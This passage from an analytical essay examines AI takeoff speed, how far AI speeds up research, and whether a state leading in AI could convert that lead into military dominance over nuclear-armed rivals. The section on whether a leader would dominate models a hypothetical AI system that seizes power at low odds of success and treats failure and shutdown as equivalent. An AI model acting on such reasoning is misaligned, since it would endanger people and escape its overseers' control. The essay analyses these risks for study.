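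Changing one input can move such dates by many years. METR, a group that measures AI abilities, found that one assumption in the 2025 model, about whether the length of tasks AI can do grows faster than exponentially, could move full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids that assumption, but it forecasts only when automation arrives, not how long takeoff lasts afterward. The 2026 update now relies most on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field still lacks independent validation of its influential models.

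The AI Futures Project's model also links early arrival with fast takeoff, since the same inputs speed up both. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because if full automation comes late, developers will have accumulated far more computing power, and takeoff could be extremely fast.

### Computing power and experiments

Automated researchers will still have to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. If AI multiplies the number of ideas but not the number of chips, many ideas will have to wait to be tested. No one knows how far extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments, and the main attempt to estimate this was inconclusive.

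Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. One study found that the efficiency of initial training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop raising capability until computing power catches up. If reality is anything like that, a developer with a fixed supply of chips could automate all of its research and still reach a point where capability stops improving.

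Progress could also stall because AI improves only some parts of the process. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the cost of that step to zero, the total only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and think it likely because AI is better at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, than at designing new architectures. The same unevenness could produce AI that improves rapidly at AI research but much more slowly at everything else. A leader might then go through a dramatic takeoff by the measures above without gaining much it could use against a rival.

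Physical research has stricter limits. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* models a researcher who picks the best available hypothesis with some probability and otherwise picks at random, while every test takes the same time. In this model, a researcher who picks the best hypothesis 90% of the time works at most nine times as fast as one who does so 10% of the time, however hard the problem is. If a tenth of the hypotheses are productive, the first researcher works only 4.8 times as fast. In the simulations, even a researcher who always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one.

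This limits only what better choices can add, not progress as a whole. The model's researcher tests one hypothesis at a time, whereas a real project could run thousands of tests at once or replace some with simulations. The ceiling also depends on how good the weaker researcher is. If that researcher picks well only once in a thousand attempts, the ceiling is 900 rather than nine. The argument is most convincing for work such as testing new weapons or materials, where experiments are slow and expensive to run in parallel. It applies less to software research, as the paper notes, though that research still needs chips.

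### How much AI speeds up research now

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies or from people estimating their own productivity. METR's trial is the exception in this table, but METR thinks its result is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

| Measure | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of Anthropic's staff, early 2026 | About 4 times | Staff's own estimates |
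| Productivity of technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers' own estimates |
| Speed of developers in METR's trial | 1.04 to 1.2 times | Measured |
| Merged lines of code per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times | Company's own data |
| Share of research decisions on which Anthropic's best model beat human researchers, April 2026 | 64%, up from 50% for 2025 models | Company's own test |
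| Share of OpenAI's research computing power spent on running coding AI | Up 100-fold in six months | Company's own data |

Most of these figures suggest that AI's contribution to AI progress has grown quickly since 2025, but none of them measures how much AI speeds up that progress. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and OpenAI's figure measures how much it uses AI, not how much it benefits.

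Cunningham and colleagues ask whether that contribution is already large enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index. On their estimates, a software improvement of about 15% raises the score by one point, and research effort and software efficiency have grown at the same rate, each roughly tripling every year. One more point on the index must therefore make research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. (Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.)

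Between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model gained 16 points. If AI had no effect on productivity at the start of that period and multiplied it by four at the end, each point added about 9%. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to multiply productivity by more than nine. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is probably an overestimate. Kokotajlo estimates a twofold gain for coding, or about 4% a point.

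The conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but the 15% threshold is shaky. Another cited estimate has software efficiency rising tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still triples each year, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a fourfold gain would already exceed it. But the surge in OpenAI's use of coding AI suggests that research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold.

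The loop is also getting stronger. Kokotajlo estimates that the extra speed AI gives programmers doubles every five months, so a speed-up of 2 becomes 3 and then 5. Epoch AI's index rises by about six points in five months. Each point would then add about 7% to programmers' speed in the first five months and 8.5% in the next five. If the trend stayed the same, the gain per point would never exceed 12%, which is short of the 15% standard, however large the speed-up became. The AI Futures Project expects the trend to steepen as full automation approaches, but these figures are for coding, and the gain for research as a whole is presumably smaller.

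Forecasts for the next few years differ. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power (which combines chips and better algorithms) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help.

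### The multiplier in a race

Taken at face value, Davidson and Houlden's probabilities imply a 40% chance that software alone produces a speed multiplier of 3 or less over a year, a 40% chance of 3 to 10, and a 20% chance of more than 10. Continued growth in computing power would raise these multipliers, while unexpected bottlenecks would lower them. A multiplier of 3 to 10 is a reasonable working range for a takeoff in which AI has fully automated AI research, though the evidence for it is thin.

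Software can't keep up such a pace for long if its limits are 6 to 16 years of progress away.

| Average speed multiplier | Time until software reaches its limits |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 to 5 years |
| 10 | 7 to 19 months |
| 30 | 2 to 6 months |

These speeds are below what some arguments for dominance require. The gap of seven or eight months between the United States and China would equal the 20 years of progress in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison only at a multiplier of about 32, the top of the range Davidson and Houlden give for the initial speed-up. Their figures also describe progress in AI, but weapons that require factories and field tests would improve more slowly. A country could still gain a decisive lead at a multiplier of 10 if a few years of AI progress were worth more in a conflict than 20 years of progress in conventional weapons.

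Takeoff duration cancels out of the comparison between two rivals only if it is the same for both. They would probably face similar returns to research, since r depends mainly on how hard the problems are, but the one with more chips could run more automated researchers and more experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. A rival with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would work a quarter as fast, so a takeoff that took the leader 10 months would take the rival 40. If the rival also started seven months later, it would finish 37 months after the leader.

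That calculation assumes the rival learns nothing from the leader. In *AI 2027*, China steals the leading company's model early in the takeoff and is still only a few months behind when the Americans must decide whether to slow down. Even without theft, two American companies with similar numbers of chips might take about equally long to get through takeoff.

The difference between rivals also depends on what drives the takeoff. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes an explosion in software alone, one that also improves chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion that also includes chip production. A software explosion could take place inside one company and would probably concentrate power there or in one country. A full-stack explosion would probably start more gradually and involve many countries and industries, so a leader would find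 it harder to go through takeoff much faster than the countries that supply it.

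## Whether capability can be turned into control before rivals respond

Even a leader that comes out of takeoff far ahead needs time to disarm rival states, take over their computer networks or capture their governments. The leader has to finish before its followers catch up and before its rivals stop it, so conversion succeeds only if

conversion time < the smaller of (how long the advantage lasts) and (notice + decide + act)

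where the last three terms are the parts of the rivals' response time. Suppose conversion takes 12 months and the advantage would last 18. Rivals need two months to notice, three to decide and six to act. They stop the leader after 11 months, although it would have stayed ahead for another seven. If secrecy delays their noticing by two months, the leader finishes one month before they can stop it.

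Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a simpler version of this condition for AI systems, comparing attack time with the sum of lag and defense time. States can respond in many ways, some much quicker than others, and the leader has to finish before the quickest response that would work.

### Noticing, deciding and acting

In an interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, those states are vulnerable for a time. This can happen even in a gradual takeoff if their governments adapt slowly.

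How soon rivals notice depends on what the leader is doing. Winter-Levy points out that using AI to analyze intelligence the leader already collects would leave few visible signs, whereas rivals could see the leader filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile-defense system. In a faster takeoff, rivals fall further behind with each month they fail to notice.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that a state could hide a project to build superintelligence, because rivals could monitor its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. The leader also can't be sure what its rivals have found out. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had access to critical American infrastructure for years before being discovered in 2023.

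The time rivals need to **decide** probably changes little in a faster takeoff. Secrecy lengthens it by making the evidence ambiguous, but governments can make some decisions in advance. They can also act too early. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, Karl Mueller distinguishes what a rival can do from what national leaders believe it can do. A government that wrongly thought it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the actor ahead in AI had any advantage to convert into control.

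The time needed to **act** ranges from minutes to many years. A state can move missile launchers out of their garrisons or put up decoys without any advanced technology, but new weapons take much longer. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon suggests that American missile defense and the US withdrawal from the treaty that had limited it contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses can't stop. Russia announced the torpedo in 2018, 16 years after the withdrawal took effect.

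AI could help rivals design such weapons faster, but they would still have to build them. A fast or secret takeoff might therefore leave rivals enough time to disperse launchers but not to build a new weapon. It also would not remove the nuclear weapons they already have.

### What a leader would have to do about nuclear weapons

A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength decide the result, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion. A country that had outgrown the rest of the world would face the same obstacle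 when confronting a nuclear-armed rival.

This protection is strongest when a state's survival or core territory is at stake. A leader that could not invade any nuclear power might still win disputes over less important territory, dominate countries without nuclear weapons, or claim most of the resources in space. In these ways it could gain a great deal of control over the world's future.

To remove the obstacle altogether, a leader would have to eliminate its rivals' ability to launch a second strike. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official whom Rodriguez interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, lists three ways to do so. The leader could destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry orders to them, or intercept the missiles after launch.

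**Submarines** are the hardest weapons to find. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might pick out faint traces of them by combining data from satellites, underwater drones and thousands of other sensors. But the defender can jam those sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers as decoys.

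**Mobile launchers** are more exposed. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and AI is well suited to finding a known type of vehicle in a mass of images. AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. Defenders can respond with netting, decoys and faster vehicles, or by moving their launchers at night and under cloud.

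**Command systems** may be easier to attack through computer networks than with bombs, since some command bunkers are 700 meters underground. Fearon expects the effects of a cyberattack to be temporary, so the leader would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications recovered. He thinks states could make these attacks much harder by isolating their systems more strictly and using randomized codes on paper.

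### Why 95% may not be enough

A "95% effective" first strike might mean one that destroys 95% of a rival's weapons. A rival with 300 warheads would still have 15, enough to devastate several cities. The phrase might also mean that the whole plan has a 95% chance of working, which leaves a one-in-20 chance of large-scale retaliation.

Even with a high chance of destroying each target, a leader can also have a much lower chance of destroying them all. If it has a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the results are independent, its chance of destroying all ten is about 60%. To have a 99% chance of destroying all ten, it would need about a 99.9% chance against each. A single survivor could be disastrous, since Winter-Levy says one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

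The leader would also have trouble estimating its chances of success, because it can't rehearse the attack on the real target. Fearon doesn't see how even a superintelligent system could estimate them reliably when success depends on thousands of uncertain steps. Simulations would rest on assumptions about things the rival keeps secret, and better reasoning can't fully replace missing information. This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on AI remaining weak. It would be somewhat weaker if the leader could get much of the missing information by reading its rival's internal communications.

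Winter-Levy and Lalwani think people who expect a fast takeoff to bring dominance underestimate these constraints. Even if AI solved the technical problems overnight, a military would still have to test the new systems, change its doctrine and rehearse a complicated operation without provoking an attack. They agree that a very fast takeoff could create dangerous periods of vulnerability, but consider an attempt at dominance a massive gamble.

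### The estimate of two to five years

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) notes that a surprise nuclear attack could start and end a great-power war within hours. Preparing such an attack would take far longer. Pimpale's more detailed analysis, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to gain the ability to disarm its rivals.

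Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038 and assumes that AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace. Either the United States or China is significantly ahead. The leader's AI systems can do most programming and routine office work and speed up hardware design, but they need not be superintelligent. These systems make known technologies, such as satellite surveillance and missile defense, cheap enough to deploy on a much larger scale. He assesses only whether this is technically possible, not whether a government would do it.

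A strike to destroy a country's nuclear weapons would be easiest as a surprise attack in peacetime, when most of the weapons are in known places and only a few submarines are at sea. If two submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, it has about a 90% chance of destroying both. Some of the attacker's weapons could arrive in under ten minutes, and Pimpale thinks the defender's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the situation and order a response.

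Missile defense would have to stop whatever survived, and today's systems are far too small to do that. The United States has 44 interceptors that could be used against long-range missiles, and Pimpale puts the accuracy of each at 55%. If each shot is independent, a 99% chance of stopping one warhead requires six interceptors, so the whole stock would cover seven warheads. He thinks AI could make it affordable to build thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space.

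The plan depends on surprise, but a rival would be unlikely to overlook the 100,000 interceptors it puts in orbit. Pimpale suggests that a leader could disguise some military satellites as civilian ones, but admits that spies might expose the scheme. Once alarmed, the rival could disperse its launchers and send more submarines to sea, which would make the attack harder.

The leader could instead build its forces openly and hope that its rivals give in, but this would give them years to prepare. Pimpale agrees that preserving the ability to retaliate tends to be easier than defending against retaliation, but argues that a leader with better AI could overcome each countermeasure faster than its rivals could adapt. This is plausible when both sides are designing complex new systems, but less convincing when the rivals only need to add another thousand cheap decoys and the leader needs a better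 satellite network to identify them.

Pimpale does not say that a seven-month lead, roughly the current American lead over China, would be sufficient. The rival's AI would reach the leader's starting level after seven months, leaving the rival 17 months of a two-year conversion, or 53 months of a five-year one, to defend itself with AI at least that good. If the lag grew to 21 months because the leader stopped selling its technology, the rival would have only three months of the two-year conversion but still 39 of the five-year one.

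### Factories and weapons

An AI system may design a good weapon quickly, but someone still has to produce it. Fearon describes the thousands of small decisions needed to turn an idea into factories, and then into something a military can use. The people making them often disagree or know things that others don't. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* predicts that rapid, secure software development will come first, then enormous productive capacity, and then the deployment of new systems at scale. Faster AI progress could shorten this sequence without changing its order.

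A simple formula shows the effect on conversion time:

conversion time = R/m + B

R is the research required, in years at the pace before takeoff, m is the speed multiplier for that research, and B is the time needed for building, testing and training. Suppose R is 10 years and B is either two years or one year, the two cases compared in the table.

| Speed multiplier for research | Conversion time if building takes 2 years | Conversion time if building takes 1 year |
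|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 years | 11 years |
| 3 | 5.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 10 | 3 years | 2 years |
| 30 | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |

Once research is 10 times faster, tripling its speed again saves only eight months, while halving the building time saves a year. Faster research still helps, but evidence about takeoff in software alone is of little use in judging whether conversion can take less than two years.

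Pimpale recognizes this limit and calls it an open question whether AI can greatly accelerate the production of military hardware.

The time needed to build his 100,000 space interceptors depends heavily on how quickly factories can double their output. If they built 1,000 in the first year and doubled yearly output every year, they would reach 100,000 during the seventh year. If they built 500 in the first six months and doubled output every six months, they would get there late in the fourth year.

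Doubling every six months is within the range that *The AI industrial explosion part 3* gives for a highly automated economy, but Pimpale's scenario requires much less automation. The lower end of his estimate would therefore need either a large initial industrial base or a less ambitious defense system.

### How large the gap has to be

Proponents of what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls the *dominance doctrine* expect superior AI to improve nearly every military capability at once. The leading actor could use the same systems to develop cyberweapons, coordinated drones, missile defenses and new weapons of mass destruction, and to automate the industries that produce them. It could then neutralize its opponents quickly, with little loss to itself, and forcibly stop their AI programs.

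A lead in many areas is harder to counter because rivals would have to defend against every method the leader might use. If any one of five methods would be enough for dominance, and each has an independent 20% chance of working, the leader has a 67% chance that at least one works.

Disarming a nuclear power is different, because Pimpale's plan requires the leader to do three things: delay retaliation, destroy or disable most of the weapons that could survive a first strike, and intercept the rest. If each has an independent 60% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is about 22%. But if all three depend mainly on having good enough AI, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance could be close to 60%.

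The best argument for the dominance doctrine is that a single lead in AI research could make every part of the plan more likely to succeed. This argument is more convincing for research than for production. A leader can copy its AI researchers to work on sensors and interceptors at the same time, but both projects would still compete for factories, rockets and trained people.

*Against racing to AGI* questions whether a slight lead would be enough to dominate rivals. It imagines a series of AI capability levels in which no single step gives a decisive advantage. A leader at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A seven-month lead would amount to 15 levels only if the leader advanced one level about every two weeks. These levels are hypothetical, so the example shows only that the required gap could be large.

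The paper's other reason comes from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies. It cites Ding and Dafoe (2023), who consider it rather unlikely that countries can quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast a leader could produce them. The lead needed probably differs by method, since a small advantage in hacking could matter before a much larger advantage in weapons design had produced any weapons.

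Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligent AI would provide a decisive military advantage over states without one only if it caused an extremely rapid or sudden leap in military capability and undermined nuclear deterrence. If military capability improved gradually, other states could keep up through their own projects, or see what was coming and intervene.

Katzke and Futerman assume, rather than predict, that superintelligence will meet these conditions, because people who want to race for it assume so. They argue that a race would then be extremely dangerous. Still, their first condition exposes a weakness in Pimpale's scenario, because a leader that takes two to five years to undermine nuclear deterrence gives its rivals that long to stop it.

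### Cyber and political routes

Hacking avoids most of the delay caused by manufacturing. The hacking group Volt Typhoon kept access to networks it had broken into for years, and AI systems have already completed long attacks on simulated networks in tests. But *Against racing to AGI* cites research from 2022 that found that even wars involving states with leading cyber capabilities had produced few cyberattacks with a very large impact.

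That record is a weak guide to what AI can do, since it predates systems able to carry out long attacks by themselves. Even so, a government that loses its networks may still have its soldiers, police and officials, and can work to restore those networks. A leading actor that wanted lasting control would have to make those people obey, or replace them.

Hacking would probably be most useful when combined with other means. Fearon thinks a leader might gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least in the short run, if it could remove every enemy intrusion from its own systems while disabling the enemy's military networks. A leader could also sabotage other AI projects to extend its lead. Both would help convert capability into power, but they would not be enough to control a nuclear-armed state.

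Persuasion has a similar problem. Fearon writes that an AI that could quickly unite large majorities behind whatever its owner wanted would have "a God-like power". He considers this fanciful, because influence campaigns on social media have so far mainly increased division and distrust. A divided country might take longer to decide on a response, which would help the leader, but division doesn't give a foreign government control of the country.

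The political route looks more promising for someone seeking power at home. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people controlling a superintelligent system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, making a successful coup far more likely. Coup leaders would not have to overcome a foreign nuclear deterrent, and they might already have access to the government and its forces. The argument rests on what such systems could do, not on a record of AI-enabled coups. A successful coup would also give its leaders control of only one state.

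### How rivals can shorten the time available

Rivals may catch up much faster than the original lead suggests if they can steal the leader's model. *Against racing to AGI* describes five security levels, of which only the highest protects against top-priority operations by the best-resourced states. It puts AI companies at level two or three and says they probably could not reach level four or five within a few months. A thief would still need factories to build weapons, but the leader could lose its advantage in AI before it had finished building anything.

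Katzke and Futerman argue that better security also gives rivals more reason to attack if it stops them from keeping up by spying. They see three ways for the leader to avoid a serious risk of war: its rivals don't understand the importance of superintelligence, don't know how close the leader is to building it, or think they can still win the race. In the third case, the race would probably be too close to give the leader the large lead it needs.

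**Preventive action** can shorten a lead without destroying the leader's project. Pimpale estimates that several kinds of cyber sabotage together might delay the project by several months. A four-month delay would reduce a seven-month lead to three. He thinks attacks on data centers would achieve little late in the race, because running an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one. He may underestimate their effect, since a leader would need a lot of computing power to run large numbers of AI researchers and engineers while converting capability into power. Acting earlier would still be better for the rival, as it was in RAND's simulations of self-feeding leads.

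Katzke and Futerman expect that a threatened state might choose a limited attack, with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping to avoid full nuclear war. In a war game they mention about a race to AI, the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players found such attacks tempting, but real governments would have much more to lose.

**Pooling resources** can increase the number of arsenals the leader has to defeat. Pimpale notes that a Chinese attack on the United States could bring in Britain and France, whose nuclear forces China might have to disarm at the same time. Each additional opponent makes it harder to defeat them all, as with rival AI systems. Allies could also share intelligence, which might help them notice a threat sooner, but they could take longer to agree on a response.

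**Threats** are faster than any of these, because a nuclear state can make them without building anything new. It could announce that certain steps, such as tracking its submarines or deploying interceptors in orbit, would lead to war. The leader might then have to stop years before it could carry out a disarming strike. Such threats are less believable when each step is small or has a civilian explanation, so a patient leader might still make some progress before anyone was willing to risk war.

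The leader can also bargain for control instead of attacking. Pimpale argues that a country falling behind should accept an unfavorable treaty early, since the terms would get worse as the gap grew. The leader might ask that country to give up its claims in space, which could seem unimportant at the time but would leave it with little influence in the long run. But the argument holds only if the weaker country expects to lose its deterrent. A government that trusts its submarines to survive would have good reason to refuse.

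## Whether a leader able to dominate would do so

A leader able to defeat or outgrow every rival might still decide not to. This decision is part of the last factor in the chain of probabilities. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives several reasons why a human organization might hold back.

People and governments mostly have limited aims. Hardly anyone would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because losing it all would hurt them more than a second fortune would help. Many also refuse to do certain things whatever they stand to gain. A leader may be unsure whether its advantage is decisive. It also needs officials, soldiers and engineers to cooperate, and some of them may fear what their own leaders would do with unchecked power. Even a successful takeover kills people, uses up money and loses goodwill.

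Mateusz uses the example of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and violently reject visitors. He argues that even an enormous technological gap may not let a country impose its will in a morally acceptable way. The example also shows that a stronger state may have little reason to dominate a weaker one, since a modern state could occupy the island but would gain little, and the islanders threaten nobody else's survival. A leader in AI would have more to gain from dominating a nuclear-armed rival with its own AI project, and such a rival could threaten the leader's survival.

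Bostrom thought these restraints would be weaker for an AI system. Suppose an attempt at dominance would multiply an actor's resources by ten if it succeeded and leave it with nothing if it failed. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally would try whenever the chance of success was above 10%, a gamble almost any government would refuse. Copies of one system with the same goals also wouldn't have to persuade each other. But developers might manage to train an AI that has modest aims or never breaks certain rules, and even a superintelligent system would have to guess at facts its rivals keep secret.

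### The American nuclear monopoly

The best-known case of a leader holding back is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. According to Dialogue Review, one option was to build up the arsenal, threaten to use it and, if necessary, carry out the threat. That would have been a *preventive* war, started to stop a rival from becoming stronger, rather than a *preemptive* one, started because an enemy attack seemed imminent.

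The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for using the monopoly in this way. Blackwell, in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, explains that Russell mainly wanted to make a nuclear world war impossible. He was prepared to accept a war in which only one side had the bomb to avoid a later one in which both did. Blackwell also lists Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann and Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, among the advocates.

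In *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, Gentile (2000) found similar ideas in official papers. Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive nuclear war in a classified memo. In 1947, a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini concluded that only offensive measures would be a generally effective defense. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that President Truman should consider changing national strategy accordingly. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs in the report they sent him because they considered this a political decision. Truman never adopted the policy and later wrote that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace".

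Historians disagree about how seriously Americans considered preventive war. The Pentagon Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008) finds "no serious American contemplation of preventive war" in these years. (The released copy omits the author's name, but its chapters match those of the political scientist George Quester's *Preemption, Prevention and Proliferation* (2009), so he presumably wrote it.) The historian Marc Trachtenberg held a similar view until his research changed his mind. He concluded that scholars have often underestimated how tempting preventive war seemed during the Cold War, according to *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012), though two of the reviewers there think he goes a little too far. Gentile's documents support Trachtenberg on how common such thinking was, but several concern striking an enemy that was already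 preparing to attack, and none became policy.

There are several explanations for American restraint. Many scientists expected the Soviet Union to need much longer to build a bomb. The United States had few bombs ready, and its army shrank from more than eight million men to fewer than two million in nine months, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. Soviet forces could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. The Office of Net Assessment report argues, however, that Truman's government could have built more bombs and kept more troops if it had wanted to preserve the monopoly. The report gives most weight to Americans' belief that they were not people who start wars. Many officials dismissed the idea of starting one without weighing its costs and benefits.

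America's atomic advantage was also less decisive than it looks in hindsight. The Harmon Report, a 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs described by Gentile, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry. It predicted that the attacks would not break the population's will to fight and might unite people behind their government. But Japan had surrendered after two bombs, and Stalin privately feared the American arsenal, so threats might have won large concessions.

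The United States probably did not have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, though it might have gained one by building many more nuclear bombs. This makes the case weaker evidence of restraint, because a country that avoids a long war it might not win could still choose world domination if it were able to achieve it. The case is better evidence that a government may not try very hard to turn a large, temporary lead into a decisive one.

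The comparison with AI has other problems. Using the nuclear monopoly meant destroying cities, whereas a leader in AI might be able to disable weapons and networks with few deaths, which would remove much of the moral objection. In 1949 the United States gained a rival that would eventually be able to deter it, but a leader in AI may fear that the next leader will rule it. AI systems might also do much of the work of governing a defeated country, which bombs can't do.

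### Confidence of success and fear of the next rival

The choice can be written as a comparison of expected values. Let p be the leader's estimate of its chance of success if it attacks, and q the chance that a rival will later dominate it if it doesn't. It attacks when

p × W + (1 − p) × F > (1 − q) × C + q × D

where W is the value of winning, F of failing, C of coexistence and D of being dominated. The left side is the same as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's rule for AI systems, and the right side spells out the danger of waiting.

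A hypothetical government values winning at 100, coexistence at 90, being dominated at 0 and a failed attack, which could bring nuclear retaliation, at −100. An ambitious ruler has the same values except for rating coexistence at only 10. An AI system also rates coexistence at 10, but it rates a failed attack at 0 because it expects to be shut down whether its own attack fails or a rival wins. The table shows how confident of success each must be before it attacks.

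| Chance that a rival later dominates the leader | Government content with coexistence | Ambitious ruler | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 55% | 10% |
| 20% | 86% | 54% | 8% |
| 50% | 73% | 53% | 5% |
| 80% | 59% | 51% | 2% |

If the government is 80% sure of success, it holds back when it puts the danger from a rival at 20% but attacks when it puts the danger at 50%. A government that would be content to share the world may therefore attack out of fear. Reassuring it about its rivals could prevent the attack, but would hardly affect the ambitious ruler, whose threshold for attacking barely depends on what rivals might do.

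### Why a short lead adds pressure

A leader with a long-lasting advantage can wait and learn more about its rivals before acting. Suppose the same government is 90% sure that an attack would succeed, and thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival will turn out to want domination and achieve it unless stopped. The expected value is 80 for attacking now and 63 for never attacking.

If the advantage will disappear before the rival's intentions become clear, these are the government's only two options, so it attacks. If the advantage lasts longer, the government can wait and attack only if the rival proves hostile. That plan is worth 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87, more than either alternative. The government's values and fears are the same in both cases, but a longer lead reduces the chance of an attack from 100% to 30%.

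But a short lead also gives the leader less time to succeed. If the government's confidence of success falls to 80%, attacking at once is worth only 60, so the government holds back. The pressure to act is therefore greatest when an advantage is large enough to use but about to end. A fast takeoff tends to create this situation because it produces a large capability gap that lasts only about as long as the leader's time lead.

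The American case fits this pattern only loosely. Two of the most prominent calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb but while the United States was still well ahead. Gentile quotes Navy Secretary Francis Matthews, who said the country should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who had long made similar arguments at the Air War College, lost his post there after recommending preventive war in an interview. The Korean War had just begun, so the end of the American nuclear monopoly was not the only reason for these calls.

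Russell moved in the opposite direction and began to favor accommodation once the Soviet Union had the bomb. The Office of Net Assessment report describes this change as logically consistent, because by then an attack could bring nuclear retaliation.

A short-lived advantage may also pass to someone less restrained. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forecasting essay, argues that if several groups hold a decisive advantage in turn, at least one of them will probably use it to secure lasting influence. If each of four successive leaders had an independent 40% chance of doing so, there would be only a 13% chance that all four held back.

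### Refusing to share

Davidson's route to dominance, in which the leader outgrows everyone else, doesn't require the leader to attack anyone, so an aversion to starting wars would do little to prevent it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, but it readily withheld nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off even Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

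Withholding AI would be harder to sustain, because it would keep costing companies and foreign customers money. In Davidson's example, a leader needs about seven doublings of output to become 128 times as large as its rival. If a government has a 90% chance of renewing its restrictions each year, it has a 48% chance of keeping them for seven years, which is long enough if output doubles annually. If each doubling takes two years, the restrictions must last 14 years, and the chance falls to 23%. Faster growth makes this form of dominance more likely partly because fewer successive governments have to renew the restrictions.

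The same arithmetic applies to a leader that could attack. If it has a 90% chance of holding back each year, it has only a 48% chance of holding back for all seven years. Dominance by force requires only one decision to attack, whereas a policy must last through every review to produce dominance by growth.

A leader might also want control only over AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a project in which the US government races to build advanced AI and establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. Russell's aim was similar, since he cared more about preventing a nuclear war than about making the Soviet Union democratic. But to enforce this control, the leader would have to inspect and coerce every country that refused it, so even a government with no wish to rule others might end up with the powers of Bostrom's singleton.

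### Who would make the choice

**An elected government** has to persuade many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or talk to the press. Quester argued, in Blackwell's summary, that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. This seems plausible for 1948, but a democracy's aversion to starting wars has limits. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq, which could not destroy American cities, partly over a suspected nuclear weapons program.

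A government can also make its opponent look like the aggressor. The Office of Net Assessment report suggests that Roosevelt may have tried this in 1941, when the US Navy operated against German submarines before the two countries were at war. If AI made the first moves of an attack bloodless and hard to trace, voters would have even less chance to object.

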